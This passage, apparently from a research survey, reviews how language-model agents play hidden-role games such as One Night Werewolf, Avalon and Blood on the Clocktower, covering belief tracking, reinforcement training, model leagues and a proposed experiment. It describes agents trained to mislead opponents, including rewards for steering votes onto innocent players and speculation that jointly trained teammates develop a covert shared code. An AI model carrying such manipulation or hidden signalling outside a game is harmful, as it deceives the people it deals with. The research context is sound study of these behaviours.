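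| Random | Yes | At random | 37% | 32% |
| Prompted | Yes | The language model decides | 62% | 37% |
| Trained | Yes | The trained component decides | 70% | 50% |

Having the model write down its beliefs made almost no difference by itself. Against Gemini players, most of the gain came from making the model choose a tactic, and training it on that choice added only eight points.

Each figure comes from 30 games, so the margins of error are wide. Against Gemini players, the trained agent won about 21 games (95% confidence interval 52% to 83%) and the plain agent about 12 (25% to 58%), so the intervals overlap slightly. Against GPT-4 players, the gap between 50% and 30% is only six games and could easily be due to chance. The versions rank similarly in both columns, which gives some support to the idea that tactics help.

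An agent can also try to confuse another player about their role. In the One Night example from *The Stackelberg Speaker*, Player 4 first planned to say only that Player 5 was suspicious. The method expanded this into a long message arguing that swaps had made Player 5 the new Seer. One reply it aimed for was Player 5 wondering why it had no information if it was now the Seer. Player 5 did reply that it was confused about its role.

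### Do agents act on their beliefs?

An agent's actions can conflict with its beliefs about other players' roles. In a Mafia game that *MafiaScope* examines, two mafia members, Logan and Finley, criticised a player, Gray. Another agent, Bailey, then moved Gray to the top of its list of suspects and later voted for Gray. But Bailey still listed Gray as a villager in its separate notes on roles, with confidence falling only from 80 to 75.

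Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, studied this in 1,080 games of nine-player Werewolf, all played by a DeepSeek model. A program kept a set of role probabilities for each agent and updated them after each public event or private observation. It used log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

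new log-odds = old log-odds + w · d · c.

Here w is how important that kind of event is, d is the direction it points, and c is how credible the agent finds the source. For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that Dave is a werewolf, and someone accuses him. With w = 1 and d = 1, the probability rises to 41% if c is 0.5, but only to 32% if c is 0.1. The researchers chose these weights by hand, so the results are not exact Bayesian probabilities.

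The program then showed some agents a summary of their beliefs, such as their top suspects.

| Who saw the beliefs | Games | Good side's wins | Actions that matched the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | Not applicable |
| Everybody | 200 | 39.0% | 21% |
| Only the good side | 150 | 25.3% | 37% |
| Only the werewolves | 150 | 31.3% | 9% |
| Everybody, with more games running at once | 100 | 30.0% | 28% |

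Showing everyone the beliefs nearly doubled the good side's win rate. The first two rows used the same 200 random seeds, and with beliefs, 58 games changed from a loss to a win for the good side while 21 changed from a win to a loss. The Witch, who can poison one player, also made fewer mistakes. Without beliefs, she poisoned a good player in 22 of the 29 games where she used her poison. With beliefs, she did so in 4 of 11.

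It isn't clear why the good side improved, and Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. The good side won more often when only the werewolves saw the beliefs than when only the good side did, although the gap is small enough to be chance. If better beliefs simply led to better decisions, giving them only to the good side should have helped it most. The agents without beliefs also had prompts that were still written around beliefs, which may have made them play worse. When the researchers repeated the second row with more games running at once, the win rate was 30%, a gain about half as large as the original.

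The 21% in the second row understates how well the agents used their beliefs because it includes werewolves, whose top suspects are their own partners and who have no reason to vote for them. When only the good side saw the beliefs, 37% of actions matched the top suspect.

Telling agents more firmly to follow their beliefs didn't help. In 80 games per version, the share of actions that matched their beliefs rose from 25% to 28%, while the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The top suspect was often only slightly more suspicious than the next, so a strict instruction to vote for that player could make agents commit to a weak guess.

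### Rewarding only the final result

Reinforcement learning trains a model by making behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. The simplest reward in a social deduction game is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tried this reward in six games. They trained one player at a time, in varying roles, while other language models with fixed weights filled the remaining seats.

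Training was unstable. In Avalon, the average reward rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25 over the whole run. In Werewolf it reached 0.88 and then fell back to 0.38, and in One Night it stayed around 0.52. A win depends on many speeches and votes by many players, so it is hard to tell from the reward which of the trained player's actions helped.

When Zhang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of four Avalon roles, still rewarding only wins, the Assassin alone showed clear and lasting improvement. If good completes three quests, the Assassin wins or loses with a single guess about who Merlin is, so the reward reflects one specific skill. Merlin, a Servant or a Minion affects the result through many small contributions, which other players can cancel out.

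The Assassin also learned to say less during the quests, often just agreeing with others, and to focus on the final guess. This works if Merlin gives himself away. The other players never changed during training, so it isn't clear how well this Assassin would do against a Merlin who had learned to hide.

### Rewarding the steps on the way

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded specific skills. For the first of these, a model read part of a game and was rewarded for naming the hidden roles correctly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved from 55% to 78% at identifying each player's side in Avalon, and from 46% to 65% at finding the wolves in Werewolf. In five-player Avalon, calling everyone good would already be right 60% of the time, so the model began at about the level of a simple rule. Other small models improved too, by 6 to 21 points. (The paper marks its Avalon curve for one model, DeepSeek-7B,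 as a placeholder for a later run.)

A second test measured whether beliefs improved as evidence built up. The Werewolf figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of wolves a model finds with the share of its accusations that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Point in the game | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, first quest | 58% | 71% |
| Avalon, second quest | 48% | 85% |
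| Avalon, third quest | 41% | 80% |
| Werewolf, first day | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, second day | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, third day | 0.34 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model's beliefs became less accurate as the game went on, even though it had more evidence. Training reversed this in Werewolf and largely reversed it in Avalon.

One experiment rewarded influence by training agents as One Night's Minion, a role that knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the Werewolf side. The Minion chose a player who wasn't the Werewolf and earned a reward when others voted for that player. The share of votes for its target rose by 28.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and between 2 and 6 for three other models. The Werewolf side's win rate rose by 48 points with DeepSeek-7B but by only 4 to 17 points with the others. The Minion knows the only Werewolf, and the task description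 mentions no role swaps, so the task tests persuasion without One Night's usual uncertainty about roles.

An agent that tries to influence other players can hurt its own side if its beliefs are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested prompting without any training, asking good players in Werewolf to write down beliefs about hidden roles, plan how to influence others, or do both. Planning influence alone lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate from 21% to 12%, while doing both raised it to 34%. Doing both also raised the win rates of four other models by 3 to 13 percentage points.

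Finally, the researchers trained one model to play every seat on one side and rewarded it for both reading and influencing other players. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to over 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained good side also won between 72% and 96% of its 100 games against each of nine other models playing the wolves.

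Besides changing the rewards, this experiment trained a whole side together, whereas the earlier one trained a single player and kept its teammates fixed. Teammates who share a model may learn to recognise each other by how they talk, much as a secret password would reveal the good players in Avalon. Wolves running on other models would not have learned to copy this style, so the wins against them don't rule out this possibility.

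Evaluators who didn't know which version they were watching rated the trained model's complete games at 2.52 out of 5 on average, up from 1.43 before training. The paper says invited people gave these ratings, but it also checks for overlap between its evaluator and the opponent Qwen3.7-Plus, which suggests that a language model gave some of them.

### When wins and losses are enough

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, got much better results from wins and losses alone. They trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games and tested it on three others. The training had two stages:

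1. The model imitated the moves of stronger models in 292 games that those models had won. This taught it the format and the basics of sensible play.
2. The model then played one seat, with frozen copies of itself as teammates and Google's larger Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. It played each deal eight times, and the training compared the results of these eight games with each other.

The second stage removes some of the noise that Zhang and colleagues had trouble with, because a move no longer looks good just because the deal was easy. In the tests, the trained model controlled every player on a team, and each figure is based on 360 games.

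| Stage of training | Wins on the three trained games | Wins on the three new games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide by GPT-5 | 42% | 43% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After 180 updates from wins and losses | 81% | 54% |
| After 240 updates | 86% | 45% |

Imitation helped only on the games it covered, while learning from results also helped on new ones. The 54% win rate on new games is probably too high, because the researchers chose the version with 180 updates because of its results on those games. When they repeated the whole training, the new-game win rate reached 51% after 60 updates and then fell to 38% after 180. Ten shorter runs averaged 46%, still above the 40% after imitation.

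Like Zhang and colleagues, He and colleagues also trained one model to play a whole team. It matched the single-seat version on the games used in training, winning 80%, but won only 47% of the new games. We would expect this if teammates who learn together pick up habits that work only in familiar games, though the researchers didn't test whether the teammates had developed a shared code.

The trained model became better at working with its team. The share of the uninformed side's votes that went to a hidden player rose from 63% after imitation to 82% on the trained games, and Seers in Werewolf reported their findings more often. But the model also copied other players' speeches almost word for word more often, in 43% of cases compared with 19% before.

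The model's gains in deception didn't carry over to a new opponent. On the hidden side, its win rate against Gemma rose from 52% to 74%, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B, which it hadn't trained with, stayed at 37.5%. On the uninformed side, the gains were similar against both opponents. The model also lied differently on the hidden side. It told fewer outright falsehoods and accused more players it knew to be innocent, which is harder to disprove.

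None of the six games lets players swap roles, but in Undercover, one of the games used for training, players start out unsure of their own side. Four players receive the same secret word, such as "vacuum cleaner", and two receive a related one, such as "lawn mower". Each player sees only their own word and must work out from the others' descriptions whether they are in the minority. A player's side never changes, unlike in One Night, so every new description is evidence about the same fact. The model's votes were about 90% accurate after imitation, and learning from results added little.

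## How well AI agents play and how much role changes explain

The best evidence of AI agents' strength in late 2026 comes from leagues in which general-purpose models play each other. The trained agents described so far mostly faced small models or fixed opponents.

### Leagues between models

Patel's benchmark of November 2026 consists of 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower. In each game, copies of one model play the whole good side and copies of another play the whole evil side. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, ranks first. It is about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. In the Elo system, a player who is D points ahead should win a share of

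1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of its games, so a lead of 430 points means about 92%. If Astra plays each side equally often, it must win at least 84% of these games as evil, because even a perfect record as good would not lift the average to 92% otherwise.

Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, attributes the lead of OpenAI's models to how they play the good side, where they are more sceptical of a single piece of evidence. He reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost equal as liars. This comparison probably refers to newer Claude models, because Astra's lead over Opus 4.6 is too large for the two to be equal on either side. Blanco also reports that Astra is 580 points above GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model from March.

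Patel writes that the games also show the limits of current models in long-term strategy and reasoning. The players on the good team who trusted a Demon because it had betrayed its own minion were copies of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer models.

The other large Clocktower league, Clocktower Radio, had rated 27 models over 1,560 games by mid-May 2026, before Astra existed. Each match consists of two eight-player games, and the models switch sides for the second game. The table shows some of the models.

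| Rank | Model | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 83% | 50% | 1737 ± 72 |
| 2 | Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 62% | 1712 ± 73 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 76% | 60% | 1699 ± 57 |
| 4 | GPT-5.5 | 77% | 48% | 1697 ± 70 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 45% | 1691 ± 62 |
| 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 1684 ± 77 |
| 7 | GPT-5.4 (low reasoning) | 79% | 52% | 1681 ± 53 |
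| 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 40% | 1617 ± 70 |
| 13 | Gemini 3 Flash (medium reasoning) | 60% | 42% | 1555 ± 49 |
| 22 | GPT-5 mini (medium reasoning) | 52% | 33% | 1386 ± 91 |
| 27 | Mistral Small 4 (high reasoning) | 19% | 17% | 1206 ± 130 |

The margins of error are so wide that the top eight models could be in almost any order. On 1 May, Kimi K2.6 was first on Clocktower Radio and had won 74% of its 34 games as evil. About two weeks later it was second, with 62%.

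Models also differ in how well they play each side. Gemini 3.1 Pro wins 81% of its games as good but only 45% as evil, while DeepSeek V4 Pro does almost equally well on both sides. Overall, the good team won 60% of the games. In 71 games the group executed the Saint, which normally makes the good team lose immediately, so these executions may account for up to 11% of evil's 629 wins.

The two leagues rank some models differently. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 is 64 points above Opus 4.6, though the margins of error are too wide to be sure that it is better. In Patel and Blanco's figures, it is about 150 points below. A rating measures a model together with its setup, and the setups differ. The leagues use the same game but give the models different instructions. Clocktower Radio makes them write down several possible worlds and condenses their memory, and it ran GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning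 setting.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in the Werewolf league of Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models compete in games (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports an earlier tournament in which seven models each played ten matches against every other model. Ten matches are too few to show reliably which model in a pair is better, since two equally good models would end up 7–3 or further apart about a third of the time.

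*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a contest held for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, with 944 agents from 76 teams. One of its four games was a six-player version of Mafia. A small group of models made so many errors, such as invalid moves, that a high rank could mean an agent had outlasted opponents that broke down. Agents also often had trouble following the rules and keeping track of the game state, although roles did not change in any of the four games. The most successful teams built explicit structure around their models to help with these problems.

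None of these leagues includes human players, so the ratings don't show how the models would do against people. The tests against people described earlier involved few games, novices or older models.

### One Night with newer models

A set of One Night trials from 2026 tested some of the models in the Clocktower table. Five players talked for five rounds, and in each round they all sent their messages at the same time. They used pseudonyms, so nobody knew which model was in which seat. The program chose all night actions at random and could repeat the same deal and night actions with different models.

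GPT-5-mini played every seat in the first games, and it played badly. In one of them Alice, a Robber who had stolen a Werewolf card, told the group she was now a Werewolf. Diana, the Minion, revealed her role, named the two original Werewolves and asked the others not to kill them. When Gemini 3 Flash played the same deal, no Werewolf or Minion confessed. The table shows how both models voted, with votes against the voter's own side in bold.

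| Player | Dealt | At dawn | Side at the vote | GPT-5-mini voted for | Gemini 3 Flash voted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Robber | Werewolf | Werewolves | Charlie | Bob |
| Bob | Werewolf | Robber | Village | **Charlie** | Alice |
| Charlie | Troublemaker | Troublemaker | Village | Alice | Alice |
| Diana | Minion | Minion | Werewolves | **Alice** | **Alice** |
| Edward | Werewolf | Werewolf | Werewolves | Charlie | **Alice** |

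Alice had taken Edward's card, and Charlie had then swapped Bob's card with Edward's. In the GPT-5-mini game, Alice and Charlie both told the others what they had done. Bob knew that he and Edward had started as the Werewolves, so he could have worked out that Alice and Edward now had the Werewolf cards and that he had joined the village. He voted for Charlie, but if he had voted for Alice, she would have died and the village would have won.

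In the Gemini 3 Flash game, Diana and Edward made the opposite mistake. Both knew Edward had been dealt a Werewolf card, and Alice said she had taken it, though she claimed it was a Villager. If they believed she had taken the card, they knew she was a Werewolf, and both needed the Werewolves to survive. Two votes for Bob would have won them the game.

The trials then tested whether stronger models do better as Werewolves. Gemini 3 Flash played every seat at first. In reruns of the same games, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it in the seats that were dealt Werewolf cards.

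| Model in the Werewolf seats | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 | 78 | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 | 79 | 40.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 78 | 41.4% |

Each rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. The models won different games, however. Flash won 21 games that Pro lost, and Pro won 20 that Flash lost. Flash and Opus each won 21 games that the other lost.

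Each model has 133 results, but the write-up of the trials describes a baseline of 100 games. The total may count every player who was dealt a Werewolf card. With five players and two Werewolves among eight cards, 100 games produce 125 such players on average. Two Werewolves in the same game usually win or lose together, so the sample would then be equivalent to only about 90 independent results, and the margins of error would be about a fifth wider.

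Even with 133 separate games, the test could miss a large effect. Each model played the same deals, so we can compare models game by game, and the difference between two models' win rates has a standard error of about five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a stronger model, the test needs that model to win about 13 percentage points more often, for example 54% of games instead of 41%. That gap equals about 95 Elo points, while Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3 Flash by only 62 on Clocktower Radio.

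Some of the replaced players had also switched to the village side by morning. If the table counts Werewolf wins, a stronger model in place of one of these players would lower the count by playing well for the village.

The equal win rates are weak evidence that role swaps cancel out a stronger model's advantage, because the same three models also have similar win rates when they play evil on Clocktower Radio, where role changes are rare. Flash wins 42% of its games as evil, Pro 45% and Opus 40%. They differ much more as good, winning 60%, 81% and 66% respectively. The One Night trials changed only the Werewolf seats, so they tested the side on which these models hardly differ.

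### Do more possible worlds make agents play worse?

Jin and colleagues argue that role changes make One Night more uncertain and complex than Werewolf. A simple version of the argument is that role swaps increase the number of possible worlds, agents do worse when there are more possible worlds, and so swaps cause the agents' failures.

In the eight-card game, a player who is dealt a Villager faces 2,520 possible deals, and counting all the ways the cards could then be swapped turns these into 34,200 possible worlds. But to vote well, the Villager only needs to know who has a Werewolf card. Without swaps, each of the other four players has one with probability 28.6%. If the Robber and the Troublemaker swap at random, this falls to 26.2%, and the Villager has a 9.5% chance of now holding one. So the Villager knows about as much about whom to vote for as before, even though there are almost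 14 times as many worlds.

Role swaps cause problems later, when players share what they saw. Without swaps, an honest Seer who saw a Werewolf card would settle the vote, but with random swaps, that card is still in front of the same player only 66% of the time.

The second step, that agents do worse when there are more worlds, has little support. In Avalon, a failed quest can rule out worlds and no quest can add any, yet the untrained Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues tested identified players' sides less accurately as the game went on. In the *SocialMaze* puzzles, a player told it is an Investigator has only 80 possible arrangements of roles to consider. GPT-4o still rarely recognised when it was really the Rumormonger, though it could follow five stated swaps without a mistake.

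These results suggest that the kind of uncertainty affects difficulty more than the amount. GPT-4o had trouble when it had to doubt what it had been told about itself, which a swap in One Night also requires. But in the puzzles, the label was false from the start and no cards moved, so this kind of failure can happen without a role change.

### The easy and the hard deal

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from Jin and colleagues, who compared two fixed deals. Gemini played every seat, and each combination of agents played 30 games. On the village side, the agent with trained discussion tactics had the highest win rate in both deals, but its lead was smaller in the hard deal. The researchers explain that the Robber takes the Werewolf card in that deal, so the new Werewolf hides while suspicion falls on the old one.

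This comparison can't show what swaps do in general, because both deals have the same number of them.

| | Easy deal | Hard deal |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps during the night | 2 | 2 |
| Players whose role changes | 4 | 4 |
| Players whose side changes | 0 | 2 |
| Werewolves among the players at the vote | 1 | 1 |
| What the Seer saw | The Robber | A Werewolf |
| Players who believe at dawn that they are Werewolves | 1 | 2 |
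| Is the Insomniac in play? | No | Yes |

In the easy deal, four players get new cards but all of them stay on the village side. In the hard deal, Player 1 joins the Werewolves and Player 4 leaves them without knowing it. Random voting would kill the Werewolf in exactly a quarter of games in both deals, so the hard deal doesn't start with worse odds for the village. If the hard deal is harder, the likely cause is that players changed sides. Player 4 still thinks it is a Werewolf, so it has a reason to lie in the morning, and its lies now hurt its own side.

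The comparison also covers only two deals. With 30 games per combination, their win rates would have to differ by about 25 points for the gap to be clearly more than chance. More games would narrow this margin but would still cover only those two deals. Jin and colleagues chose the deals after people had judged how difficult they were. A deal can look difficult for many reasons, so a gap in win rates wouldn't show that the side changes caused it.

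Their result also concerns one method's advantage over others. A trained agent's lead can shrink because the village wins less often or because the other versions catch up, and these would have different implications for how hard the role assignment is.

### Other reasons for the failures

One Night also lacks some of the difficulties of other games, since it has only one night and one vote, and the whole discussion fits easily into a model's prompt. A Clocktower agent has to keep a story consistent for days and, on Clocktower Radio, work from a condensed summary of the game. Patel mentions weak long-term strategy as a limit, but it has little time to matter in One Night. A comparison between the two games would therefore mix the effects of role swaps and game length, which could cancel out.

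Roles that swap cards also give the village information. The Robber looks at another player's card, as the Seer can, so without the Robber one fewer player has seen someone else's card. A Werewolf whose card is swapped away may know who its partner was, and can now name that partner to the village. In the GPT-5-mini game, Bob was the only villager who could be sure of both Werewolves, because he had been one himself. A strong team might therefore do better with swaps than without them.

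Win rates also differ widely between studies in which no role ever changes. The Werewolves won most of their games in the study by Agarwal and colleagues but none of Mittal's games without a Jester, which used the same software with more players and no Seer. If Mittal's games had also included a Robber, a researcher could have attributed the whole difference to it. Studies of One Night, Avalon and Clocktower usually differ in the game, the model and the prompt at once, so comparing their win rates can't show how much any one of these matters.

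Clocktower also has role changes, and on Clocktower Radio a minion took over as the Demon in at most 179 of the 1,560 games, or 11%. Comparing these games with the rest would be misleading too, because in 137 of them the minion was the Scarlet Woman, who takes over when the Demon dies early enough. The Demon's death usually means that the good side had just executed the right player, so good was already playing well in these games.

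### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A better test would change only the swaps. The same models would play the same deals, with the same targets for every night action, in four versions of One Night:

| Version | What happens at night | What players learn in the morning | Difficulties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cards move in secret | Nothing extra | Outdated information and doubt about one's own role |
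| No swaps | The Robber looks at a card but leaves it, and the Troublemaker does nothing | Nothing extra | Neither |
| Private notice | Cards move in secret | Each player learns its own final role | Outdated information about other players |
| Public swaps | Cards move | The moderator announces which places exchanged cards, in order | Players must apply the swaps, and may not know what their new card is |

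The Robber should still look at a card in the version without swaps. If a Villager replaced the Robber, the village would also lose the information the Robber gets from looking, and the loss of this information could explain any change in the results. The number of Werewolves among the players is the same in all four versions, because no card moves to or from the centre.

Win rates alone would still be hard to interpret, since removing the swaps might change who should win even between perfect players. To help with this, a program that lists all the possible worlds could play some of the seats in every version. If the agents fall further behind the program when cards move in secret, the swaps are harder for them than the rule change alone would explain. Agents could also estimate, before voting, how likely each player is to hold a Werewolf card. Comparing these estimates with the true cards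 would separate bad deduction from bad persuasion.

The two middle versions help identify the cause. If agents improve greatly when they learn their own final role, most of the difficulty comes from not knowing which side they are on. If they improve only when the swaps are public, most of it comes from working out which cards moved. If they do equally badly in all four versions, role changes explain little, and lying or general weaknesses in discussion are more likely causes.

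An 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in win rate would take about 390 games per version, and a five-point difference would take about 1,570. Each game should use a new deal, shared by all four versions, so that the result doesn't depend on two hand-picked deals. Every version should be tested with at least two models and two prompts. This wouldn't require four times as many games, because each game would count towards several comparisons.

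Jin and colleagues paid about $0.80 to $1.20 per five-player game with GPT-4. At that rate, 6,280 games would cost a manageable $5,000 to $7,500, although models that reason at length would cost more. Patel spent about $20,000 on his Clocktower benchmark.
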